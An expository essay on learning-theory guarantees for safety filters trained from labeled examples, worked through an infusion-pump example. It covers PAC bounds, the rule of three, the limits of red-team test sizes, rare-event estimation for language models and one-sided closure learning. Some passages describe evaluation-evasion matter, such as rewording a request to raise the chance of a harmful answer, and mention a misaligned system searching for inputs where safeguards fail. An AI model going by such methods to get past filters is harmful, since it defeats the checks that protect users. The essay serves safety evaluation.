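# What safety guarantees are possible when harm is defined only by labeled examples

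## The problem: a harmful set known only through examples

Many AI systems pass what they read or write through a safety filter, a program that allows some content and blocks the rest. Usually nobody has written down exactly what the filter should block. Instead, people label many examples as harmful or acceptable, and a learning algorithm produces a rule that fits those labels. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how reliable such a rule is on unlabeled cases. Its results show that if certain assumptions hold and there are at least a specified number of examples, the rule's errors stay within stated limits.

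Companies already base large decisions on the quality of these filters. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These filters did not yet meet the standard he thought more capable models require (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

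### Why people leave harm to examples

People recognize many things that they cannot define. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which introduced the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, notes that people can recognize a table but find it hard to state the procedure they use. Valiant counted a program as learned if a machine had acquired it by any means other than explicit programming, and asked which concepts a machine could acquire that way in a feasible number of steps. Harm also seems easier to recognize than to define. A moderator can usually tell a threat from a joke but would struggle to write a test that does the same.

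AI companies do define harm in written safety policies, but the usual filter is never given them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled under a policy, and infers the policy only from what those examples have in common. The models released with that announcement take the written policy as input each time they classify content, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

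Labeled examples are still useful when a model can classify content by reading a written policy. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models, and suggested training such a classifier for more complex risks. It had also trained its internal policy-reading model by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments, so that model still learned from examples how to interpret a policy.

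### A pump with two settings

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Each setting is a pair of numbers, the dose rate in milliliters per hour and the duration in hours. Suppose the safe settings are exactly those with a rate between 2 and 10 and a duration between 1 and 6. Anything less fails to treat the patient, and anything more is an overdose. On a chart of duration against rate, the safe settings fill a rectangle, but nobody knows where its edges are. Experienced nurses can label individual settings safe or harmful, and the manufacturer wants the pump to refuse the harmful ones. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses nearly the same example, in which a learner has to work out the ranges of weight and height that define "medium build" from a list of men classified one by one.

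A *behavior* is one thing that a system might do or output, such as a single setting in the example. The *harmful set* is all behaviors that are in fact harmful, which in the example is everything outside the rectangle. The *learner* is the algorithm that turns labeled behaviors into a *filter*, a rule that permits or blocks each behavior, including unlabeled ones. The filter can go wrong by permitting a harmful behavior or by blocking a harmless one.

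| | Filter permits | Filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behavior | Missed harm | Correct |
| Safe behavior | False alarm does not arise; correct | False alarm |

The usual measure of success adds the two mistakes together. In the standard setting, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) lay out in *Understanding Machine Learning*, behaviors arrive at random from some fixed distribution that the learner does not know. (Hospitals use some pump settings far more often than others.) The error of a filter is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on the next behavior to arrive:

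error = Pr(missed harm) + Pr(false alarm)

This sum can be very misleading when harm is rare. If one setting in a thousand is harmful, a pump that permits every setting has an error of only 0.1 percent but misses every harmful one.

Sometimes all the labeled examples come from one class. A hospital's incident reports list pump settings that hurt someone, while its pump logs hold thousands of settings that nobody has judged harmful or safe. *Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning* uses labeled examples from one class and a pool of unlabeled examples.

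### Harm, labels and flags

The harmful set is the set of settings that injure patients. It is easily confused with the settings that nurses call harmful and the settings that the filter blocks. Defining harm formally is also a hard problem. Learning theory mostly treats the labels as the truth, so its theorems concern how much the filter's decisions differ from the nurses' labels.

Suppose the nurses have always considered 11 milliliters per hour for 3 hours safe, out of habit, although it is an overdose. A filter that reproduces their judgment perfectly will show no errors on any test they label, but it will permit the overdose every time. More labels from the same nurses would not reveal the problem.

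### What five labels settle

We assume for now that the nurses label correctly. With each setting written as (rate, duration), they mark (4, 2), (6, 4) and (8, 3) as safe, and (12, 3) and (5, 8) as harmful. What these labels establish about other settings depends on the *concept class*, the collection of sets that the learner considers possible candidates for the safe set. Here, it contains all rectangles with sides parallel to the axes of the chart. The rectangles that agree with all five labels form the *version space*.

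The labels also determine whether some unlabeled settings are safe. Every rectangle that contains the three safe settings also contains (7, 3), so (7, 3) is safe. A rectangle that contained both (8, 3) and (13, 3) would also contain (12, 3), which is harmful, so (13, 3) is harmful too. But the labels don't determine whether (9, 3) is safe. The rectangle with rates from 4 to 8 and durations from 2 to 4 excludes it, the rectangle with rates from 3 to 11 and durations from 1 to 7 includes it, and both fit every label. A filter built on the small rectangle raises a false alarm at (9, 3), and one built on the large rectangle permits (10.5, 3), which is a missed harm.

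The deductions about (7, 3) and (13, 3) hold only in the *realizable* case, where the true set belongs to the concept class and the labels are correct. A real pump could easily fall outside this case. If overdose depends on the total amount of drug, which is rate times duration, the upper edge of the safe set is a curve and no rectangle matches it. *Agnostic* results assume neither a matching candidate nor correct labels, but their guarantees are weaker. By Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's definition, an agnostic learner succeeds if its error is not much larger than that of the best rule in the class, even if that rule is poor.

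How much we can learn from a set of labels also depends on how rich the class is. The standard measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For rectangles it is 4. If four settings are at the tips of a diamond, then for each of the 16 ways to label them safe or harmful, some rectangle contains exactly the safe ones. No five settings allow this. Any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest of the five also contains the remaining setting, so no rectangle can exclude that one alone.

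### No free lunch

If the safe set can be any set of settings, not just a rectangle, the labels no longer determine whether (7, 3) is safe. Removing (7, 3) from any candidate safe set that fits the labels and includes it gives another candidate that fits them equally well. The same is true of every unlabeled setting, no matter how many other settings are labeled.

The "no free lunch" theorems make this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a small case with bowls of oatmeal, and the same count applies to the pump. If the pump has only two rates and four durations, it has eight settings. Suppose the nurses label six of them. The other two could both be safe, both be harmful, or be one of each in either order, which makes four possibilities. Whatever the filter predicts for these two settings, it is right about both in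 one possibility, right about one in two possibilities, and wrong about both in the last. Averaged over the four possibilities, its error rate on the unlabeled settings is one half, the same as random guessing.

The no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David concerns the worst case, so it is relevant even to someone who doesn't care about the average over all conceivable harmful sets. For any learner, and any number of labels m smaller than half the number of possible behaviors, there is a harmful set and a distribution of behaviors for which a perfect filter exists, but the learner's filter has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

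1. Take 2m behaviors, all equally likely. A sample of m labels covers at most m of them, so at least half remain unseen.
2. Fix one unseen behavior and sort all possible labelings of the 2m behaviors into pairs that differ on that behavior alone. The learner receives the same sample under both labelings of a pair and returns the same filter, which is therefore wrong about the unseen behavior under exactly one of them.
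3. Averaged over all labelings, the filter is thus wrong on half of the unseen behaviors, or at least a quarter of the whole.
4. Some labeling must be at least as bad as the average, so under it the expected error is 1/4 or more. Since an error cannot exceed 1, an expectation of 1/4 forces the error to reach 1/8 at least one time in seven.

The same proof applies to any concept class that includes every possible labeling of some set of 2m behaviors. So if the VC dimension is infinite, no number of labels can guarantee a low error for every set in the class.

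The one way around the argument is to block everything except the settings that nurses have marked safe. If the labels are correct, this filter never misses a harm, whatever the harmful set is. In the eight-setting case, it misses no harm under any of the four possibilities and raises one false alarm on average. Its serious drawback is that it never permits anything new. To permit even one unlabeled behavior and promise something about it, the learner needs an assumption that rules out some candidates.

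Researchers disagree about how discouraging this is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the popular reading that all learning algorithms are equally good. They argue that giving every labeling the same weight amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks favor rules with that structure. This reasonably explains why learned filters often work, but it does not provide a guarantee from labels alone. The shared structure is itself an assumption, and even if many problems have it, a particular harmful set may not.

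Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the matter by treating the concept class as a second input to the learner, alongside the data. Any guarantee about the filter is then conditional on an assumption about the class, such as that the safe settings form a rectangle. Labels cannot confirm this assumption, but they can refute it, since a harmful setting between two safe ones on the same horizontal line shows that no rectangle fits. A broader class makes the assumption easier to believe but leaves more settings undecided after the same number of labels. A class may also be computationally infeasible to learn even when the labels would in principle suffice. Valiant pointed out that if a cipher withstands an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted, then no feasible learner can reconstruct the encryption function from examples, even though anyone who holds the key can compute it easily.

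### The kinds of guarantee

Once a concept class is in place, there are several different things that one might promise about a filter.

- Its average error is low. The usual form is a *PAC bound*, for "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1−δ over the sample, the error is at most ε on the distribution the sample came from. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, such as one setting drawn over and over, and the ε for details that any finite sample leaves out. As the essay *VC Theory Overview* stresses, this takes for granted that behaviors which were rare in training stay rare in use.
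- It never permits harm. This is a *one-sided guarantee*, and Valiant's original definition of learning had this form: the learned rule "never says yes when it should not", though it may say no to a small share of the cases that deserve a yes. If yes means safe, that is no missed harm and a few false alarms.
- It is right eventually. In *identification in the limit*, the learner names the right set after some finite time and never changes its mind again. Nobody can say in advance when that time comes, and for some policies no program can decide every case at all.
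- It is right or silent. The filter answers only where it is sure. Elsewhere it resorts to *abstention*, which means that it declines to judge the behavior and either blocks it or asks a person.
- It is no worse than a trusted source by more than a known factor. If nurses working by hand choose a harmful setting once in 10,000 times, a pump with a tenfold guarantee does so at most once in 1,000.

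## Bounds on average error, and how many labels they take

The number of labels a PAC bound requires depends on the average error ε it allows, the probability δ of an unrepresentative sample, and the size of the concept class. For a finite class, the calculation takes a few lines.

### Finite classes

Suppose each of the four edges of the pump's safe rectangle (lowest and highest rate, shortest and longest duration) has 32 possible positions. The concept class C then has at most 32⁴ = 2²⁰ candidates, a little over a million. Assume that one of them is the true safe set and that the nurses correctly label m settings picked at random from those that hospitals use. The learner returns any candidate that agrees with all m labels.

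1. Take a candidate whose true error is above ε. It gives the right answer on a random setting with probability below 1−ε, so it agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1−ε)^m.
2. The learner can return a bad candidate only if at least one of them survives. There are at most |C| bad candidates, so this happens with probability at most |C|(1−ε)^m.
3. Since (1−ε)^m is at most e^(−εm), the probability stays below δ whenever

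m ≥ (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 2²⁰ candidates and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 13.9 + 4.6 = 18.5. An error of at most one in a thousand therefore requires about 18,500 labels, and an error of at most one in a million requires about 18.5 million.

The number of labels needed depends much more strongly on ε than on the other two quantities. At ε = 0.001, doubling the number of candidates adds only about 700 labels, and cutting the risk of an unlucky sample from one in a hundred to one in a million adds about 9,200. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the total by ten. This is the main obstacle for safety, where the tolerable error is often tiny.

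### Infinite classes and imperfect candidates

If the rectangles' edges can sit anywhere, the class is infinite, so ln|C| is infinite too and gives no useful bound. The VC dimension, d, replaces it. Rectangles can label 100 settings in at most about 4.1 million ways, out of roughly 10³⁰ possible labelings, even though there are infinitely many rectangles. In general, the number of ways to label m settings grows no faster than mᵈ, so its logarithm stays small enough for a similar proof to work.

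Blumer and colleagues proved that m labels are enough when m is at least the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε). For the pump, with d = 4, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 437,000 labels. A proof that uses the geometry of rectangles lowers this to (4/ε)ln(4/δ), or about 24,000. Better proofs cannot remove the dependence on ε. According to the central theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, any learner that succeeds for every set in the class needs a number of labels at least proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

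Control engineers use bounds of the same form. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) certify that a machine with unknown dynamics will probably stay inside a safe region at its next step. One of their methods limits the error to (2/m)(ln(1/δ) + k), where k is the number of adjustable parameters. With four parameters and δ = 0.01, an error of 0.001 takes about 17,200 samples. This method requires a convex optimization problem, in which every local optimum is a global one. Their VC-based method covers more general cases but typically needs more samples.

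All of these figures assume a perfect candidate. In the agnostic case every candidate may make mistakes, and the textbook bound for a finite class becomes

m ≥ 2 ln(2|C|/δ) / ε²

For the pump's 2²⁰ candidates, this is 38 million labels at ε = 0.001 and 38 trillion at ε = one in a million. The number grows with the square of 1/ε because one wrong answer no longer rules a candidate out. The learner has to compare error rates instead, perhaps 1.0 percent against 1.1 percent. A rate measured on m labels fluctuates by up to about 1/√m, so halving the fluctuation takes four times as many labels. Even with that many labels, ε limits only how far the chosen candidate's error can exceed the best candidate's.

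### Large neural networks

Most safety filters today are neural networks, and these formulas guarantee almost nothing about them. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each is one of 2^(16 billion) candidates. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so a 1 percent error bound would take about 1.1 trillion labels. With 100,000 labels, the bound is far above 100 percent, so every filter satisfies it. The VC version does no better, because the VC dimension of an ordinary network is at least roughly its number of weights.

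Trained networks usually do far better on new data than this would suggest, and theorists have partly closed the gap by counting fewer candidates. Suppose training changes a network so little that 10,000 bits can describe the change, in a code the developers fixed before they saw any labels. The learner is then choosing among 2^10,000 candidates, and a perfect fit to 100,000 labels limits the error to about 7 percent. In 2017, Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related idea to bound the error of networks that sorted handwritten digits at roughly 16 to 22 percent, when the measured error was around 3 percent. Later work obtained bounds better than guessing for language models with billions of weights, but those bounds apply to predicting the next word, not to detecting harm.

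So the bounds for large networks can guarantee a lower error rate than a coin toss, but they are still far above the one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million rates that a safety filter might need. A developer who wants to know a filter's error rate therefore has to measure it.

### Testing a finished filter

Suppose developers train a filter on one set of labels, freeze it, and then test it on n new labeled examples picked at random. They chose the filter before seeing the test labels, so there is only one candidate. This makes ln|C| zero, whatever the size of the network, and the PAC formula becomes n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a filter that makes no errors on the n examples has an error rate of at most about 3/n.

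Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in 1983 that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the filter makes one error in the test, and to about 7.8/n if it makes three. These figures come from the exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to harmful outputs. When a test finds no errors, the method's lower limit is always zero, so the test cannot distinguish a harmless system from one that fails rarely.

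A filter needs 3 million trials without an error to bound its error rate at one in a million. Even at that rate, a heavily used filter can fail many times, because the expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 2,500 times a day.

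Public safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and calculates how often an unsafe model would pass without giving any harmful answers.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
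| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A result of no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, limits the failure rate to at most 0.57 percent, or one in 174. This is useful evidence about common failures, but almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers.

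The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and the test labels are fresh. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them tends to handle the rest. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a test is as informative as one with about 29 percent as many independent prompts. Reusing a test set also weakens the bound. If developers try 1,000 versions of a filter on the same test and keep one with no errors, the limit on its error rate rises from 3/n to about 10/n.

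Developers do not always publish enough information to apply the rule. Kaur describes a report by Anthropic on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt but counted prompts rather than harmful answers, so readers cannot calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate a user would encounter. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) similarly argues that a reported 0 percent means little without the number of trials and a rounding convention.

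### Very high reliability

The same arithmetic applies to testing aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

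Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help much. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen with each repair. The program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by a different calculation. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only a 50 percent chance of running another t hours without failing. Anyone who claims much more than this is relying on what they believed before the test. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical life of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before testing begins.

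Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good track record could supply that belief. If a development method has produced n successful systems and no failures, the same kind of calculation gives the next system a success probability of (n+1)/(n+2), which is 90 percent after eight successes. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. Retraining a filter raises the same problem, because the earlier failure-free trials tested the old filter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, treats ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

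A content filter is easier to test than a flight computer because it can process millions of recorded messages in parallel. Butler and Finelli recognized that some systems can be tested faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching their target takes only about 1.3 years of testing. But someone must also check whether each answer was right, which they noted can take much longer than producing it. For a filter, this checking takes the most time. At 30 seconds per label, 3 million labels take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time person. A bound of one in a billion would take 1,000 times as long.

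### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Researchers have also tried to estimate rare failures of language models without waiting for them to happen. The most direct approach makes the failures more common and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They weight each answer sampled from the altered model by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give some harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

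Their results also show how much a quick test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia, without changing its meaning, also raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

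Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. At intervals, they copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward harm and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, their best version was roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version guided only by the harm score of the unfinished text was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

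In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from test queries. They measure how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behavior, plot how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extend the curve. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

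There is little evidence about still lower probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only in very small models, and each event was the model outputting one particular word or symbol. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate the probability.

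These techniques save a lot of computing, and a developer with access to a model's weights should probably use them. But I would not treat them as a replacement for the 3/n bound.

A program has to decide which sampled answers are harmful, and the estimate omits any harm the program fails to recognize. The estimate can also be too low, with no warning, if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original produces.

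### What average error hides when harm is rare

When harm is rare, even a filter that blocks nothing has a low error. If one behavior in 10,000 is harmful, its error is 0.01 percent, which satisfies a PAC bound with ε = 0.001 (0.1 percent).

A filter that is right 99 percent of the time on harmful behaviors, and 99 percent of the time on safe ones, has a hundred times that error. It is obviously more useful, but it has its own problem. Out of a million behaviors, it does the following:

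| | Blocks | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful behaviors | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 safe behaviors | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 behaviors it blocks are harmful, so people who review the blocked behaviors would find 101 harmless ones for every harmful one.

Bounding the two kinds of error separately is therefore better, but it takes many labels when harm is rare. By the rule of three, showing that a filter misses at most 1 percent of harmful behaviors takes about 300 harmful examples with no misses. If one in 10,000 behaviors is harmful, finding 300 takes about 3 million random labels. By the PAC formula, a 1 percent limit on missed harm for the pump's 2²⁰ candidates takes about 1,850 harmful examples, which means labeling about 18.5 million random settings. Bounding the overall error at one in a million takes the same number of labels, because missing 1 percent of harms that occur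 once in 10,000 settings is an error of one in a million.

Developers can save labels by concentrating on messages that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a crude first filter flags 1 percent of all messages, including 90 percent of the harmful ones. Nearly one flagged message in 100 is harmful, so finding 300 harmful examples takes about 33,000 labels. But the other 10 percent of harmful messages are spread among the unflagged ones at a rate of about one in 100,000, and finding 300 of those would take some 30 million labels. The final filter is also most likely to miss these messages, since the first filter already missed them.

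Average error also counts all mistakes equally. For the pump, permitting 10.5 milliliters per hour and permitting 100 each count as one error. The essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* notes that even when theory limits how many errors a learner makes, it does not determine when they occur, so one may fall on a pivotal decision.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* limits missed harm directly. It belongs to a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s. It works with any filter that gives higher harm scores to behaviors that seem more harmful, and it sets the score at which the filter starts to block.

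1. Collect n harmful examples that the developers did not use to train the filter.
2. Choose α, the share of harmful behaviors that it is tolerable to miss.
3. Score the n examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = ⌊α(n+1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and take the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
5. Block every behavior that scores at or above the threshold.

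With 199 harmful settings and α = 5 percent, k is 10, so the pump blocks any setting whose score is at least the tenth-lowest score among the harmful settings.

The filter misses the next harmful behavior with probability at most α, provided that this behavior is *exchangeable* with the n examples. Cases are exchangeable if every order of arrival is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. The next harmful score is then equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the ranking (ties can only make a miss less likely). The filter misses the behavior only if its score falls in one of the lowest k places, which has probability k/(n+1), and this is at most α. In the example, this probability is 10/200, or 5 percent.

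If α(n+1) is less than 1, k is zero and there is no threshold, so the filter has to block everything. Avoiding this requires at least 99 harmful examples for a 1 percent bound and 999,999 for a bound of one in a million.

The conformal guarantee requires only 99 examples, compared with 300 for the rule of three, because it averages over the choice of calibration examples as well as over the next case. A filter calibrated on a single set of 99 examples has a 37 percent chance of missing more than 1 percent of harmful behaviors, and a 5 percent chance of missing more than 3 percent. Anyone who wants 95 percent confidence that their own filter misses at most 1 percent still needs 299 examples.

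The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the scores, so the method works with a neural network of any size. Worse scores make the filter block more safe behaviors. If the scores were random, the filter would have to block about 99 percent of safe behaviors to meet a 1 percent bound on missed harm. The bound is also an average over all kinds of harm, so if one kind makes up 1 percent of the harmful cases, the filter could miss every instance of it and still meet a 1 percent bound.

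Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Developers who lack the time to label millions of random messages take harmful examples from incident reports or from testers who try to provoke the system. These examples may differ from the harmful behaviors that occur in use, and if they do, the guarantee does not apply.

### The Enumeration Paradox

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that learning safety from examples is contradictory. The argument, which Yao calls the *Enumeration Paradox*, has four steps.

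1. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules that govern complex behavior.
2. A safe system must obey safety rules that nobody can spell out for every context.
3. A model learns a rule by generalizing from examples, so developers must provide comprehensive examples that mark the rule's boundaries.
4. To produce comprehensive examples, they would need complete knowledge of the rule in every context. That is the list which, by step 1, they cannot write.

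Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

The third and fourth steps do not hold for average error. The PAC proof relies on randomly picked behaviors and a person who can judge each one as it comes up, not on a list of harms. The nurses can label 18,500 settings without knowing where the edges of the rectangle are, and the learner will still find a good approximation to it. The examples don't have to be comprehensive, because the concept class determines the labels of many unlabeled cases. The class may be wrong, but assuming a class is much less demanding than writing a complete list of harms.

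Yao also argues that rare disasters make the necessary data unobtainable, since learning about a disaster with probability p takes more than 1/p samples. The arithmetic is correct and agrees with the rule of three, but needing a few million labels for a one-in-a-million event is not a contradiction. The examples also don't have to be disasters that happened. A nurse can label a setting as an overdose without using it on a patient.

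The paradox is a stronger argument against perfect safety, which Yao defines as no harm on any input. A PAC bound never guarantees this, because it allows an error rate of up to ε. Yao adds that for any finite set of tests, some system passes all of them and still fails catastrophically on an untested input. This is correct and closely related to the no-free-lunch theorems. But "logically impossible" is too strong even for perfect safety, since a pump that permits only settings correctly marked safe never permits harm and needs no list of harms, though it isn't very useful.

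Yao demands worst-case guarantees because a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the inputs on which its safeguards fail. A human attacker would do the same. If a filter misses one harmful request in a million in ordinary use, an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly, and the filter will miss it every time. Average error is therefore a poor measure for a filter that people are trying to defeat, though it is reasonable for the pump, where nobody is looking for the overdose that it permits.

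## Learning a rule that never permits harm

A filter with a one-sided guarantee never permits harm, even when an attacker searches for its mistakes. The usual way to get this guarantee is to learn from safe examples only. Papers on the subject call safe examples "positive", so a "false positive" here is a harmful case that the filter permits.

### The closure method

The learner starts with a concept class of possible safe sets and discards every candidate that leaves out one of the safe examples. It then permits a behavior only if all the remaining candidates contain it. The behaviors it permits form the *closure* of the examples. In the realizable case this filter never permits harm, and the proof takes two lines:

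1. The true safe set is in the class and contains every safe example, so it is one of the remaining candidates.
2. The filter permits only what all the remaining candidates contain, so everything it permits is in the true safe set.

The proof doesn't involve probability, so the guarantee holds for any number of examples, however the developers chose them. An attacker can't find a harmful behavior that the filter permits, because there are none. No other filter can permit more on the same evidence and keep the guarantee. If a filter permits a behavior outside the closure, at least one remaining candidate excludes that behavior, and that candidate may be the true safe set.

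For the pump, the closure is the smallest rectangle containing the safe settings. With safe labels at (4, 2), (6, 4) and (8, 3), the pump permits rates from 4 to 8 and durations from 2 to 4. The nurses' harmful labels would not change this rectangle, because the settings they labeled harmful all lie outside it.

The cost of the method is false alarms, and more examples reduce it. Draw four strips just inside the edges of the true rectangle, each wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the safe settings that hospitals use. If at least one example lands in each strip, then everything the pump wrongly blocks lies inside the strips, which is at most a share ε of safe use. The chance that m random examples all miss a given strip is at most (1−ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/4). For four strips the total is at most 4e^(−εm/4), and this stays below δ when

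m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 351 examples. If each setting had ten numbers instead of two, the rectangle would have 20 sides, and the same argument would require about 2,400 examples.

Only this limit on false alarms depends on where the examples come from. If a hospital starts using the pump differently, the pump may refuse many more safe doses, but it still won't permit an overdose. A PAC bound wouldn't rule out overdoses after such a change.

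### Which classes safe examples can teach

The closure never misses a harm in any realizable class, but in some classes it blocks nearly everything. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) credit Natarajan (1987), Shvaytser (1990) and Kivinen (1995) with identifying the classes that avoid this. A learner that sees only safe examples can guarantee no missed harm and few false alarms exactly when the *finite intersections* of the class, meaning all the sets formed by intersecting finitely many candidates, have finite VC dimension. These sets matter because the closure is itself an intersection of candidates.

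Rectangles pass this test because the overlap of two rectangles is either another rectangle or empty, so taking overlaps leaves the VC dimension at 4.

Half-planes fail the condition for learning a rule that never permits harm. Suppose a pump delivers two sedatives, and a pair of doses is harmful when some weighted sum of them exceeds a limit, but the weights and the limit are unknown. On a chart of one dose against the other, the safe pairs form a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, so they are easy to learn to a low average error from examples labeled safe or harmful. But intersections of half-planes can form any convex polygon. Given any number of points on a circle, we can choose any subset and find a convex polygon that contains those points and none of the others, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite.

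Suppose the safe pairs that doctors prescribe all lie on a circle. The closure is then a polygon with the examples at its corners, and every other point on the circle falls outside it. The pump will therefore refuse every prescribed pair that is not among its examples, even with ten million examples.

### Letting the learner ask

In Valiant's original model, which was also one-sided, the learner received random positive examples and could ask an expert to label any case it chose. In May 2026, Hanneke and colleagues published the first full characterization of what a learner can learn in this model when behaviors are described by a finite list of yes/no features.

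They proved that a class is learnable if and only if any set of safe examples can be certified with a number of questions that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features. A set is certified when every candidate still consistent with the answers contains all of its examples. The learner then permits the closure of the answers. Because only a few answers determine this closure, it belongs to a fairly small class of sets, and a standard argument limits the false alarms.

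Questions make half-planes learnable. For the two sedatives, the method is as follows:

1. Draw the smallest convex polygon around the safe examples.
2. Pick a corner of the polygon and extend the two edges that meet there. Add a third line on the far side, so that the resulting triangle encloses the whole polygon.
3. Ask whether the triangle's three corners are safe. If they all are, permit the triangle and stop. If not, try the next corner of the polygon.

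If a triangle's three corners are safe, the whole triangle is safe, because any half-plane that contains three points also contains the triangle between them. At least one triangle will have three safe corners. If a line parallel to the true boundary slides toward the polygon from the harmful side, it first touches the polygon at a corner, and the two extended edges at that corner lead away from the harmful side. In the circle example, the triangle covers all of the circle except a few short arcs.

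With d doses instead of two, the number of examples in Hanneke and colleagues' bound grows roughly as d²/ε and the number of questions roughly as d³. Their algorithm does not run in polynomial time, and whether a faster one exists is an open problem.

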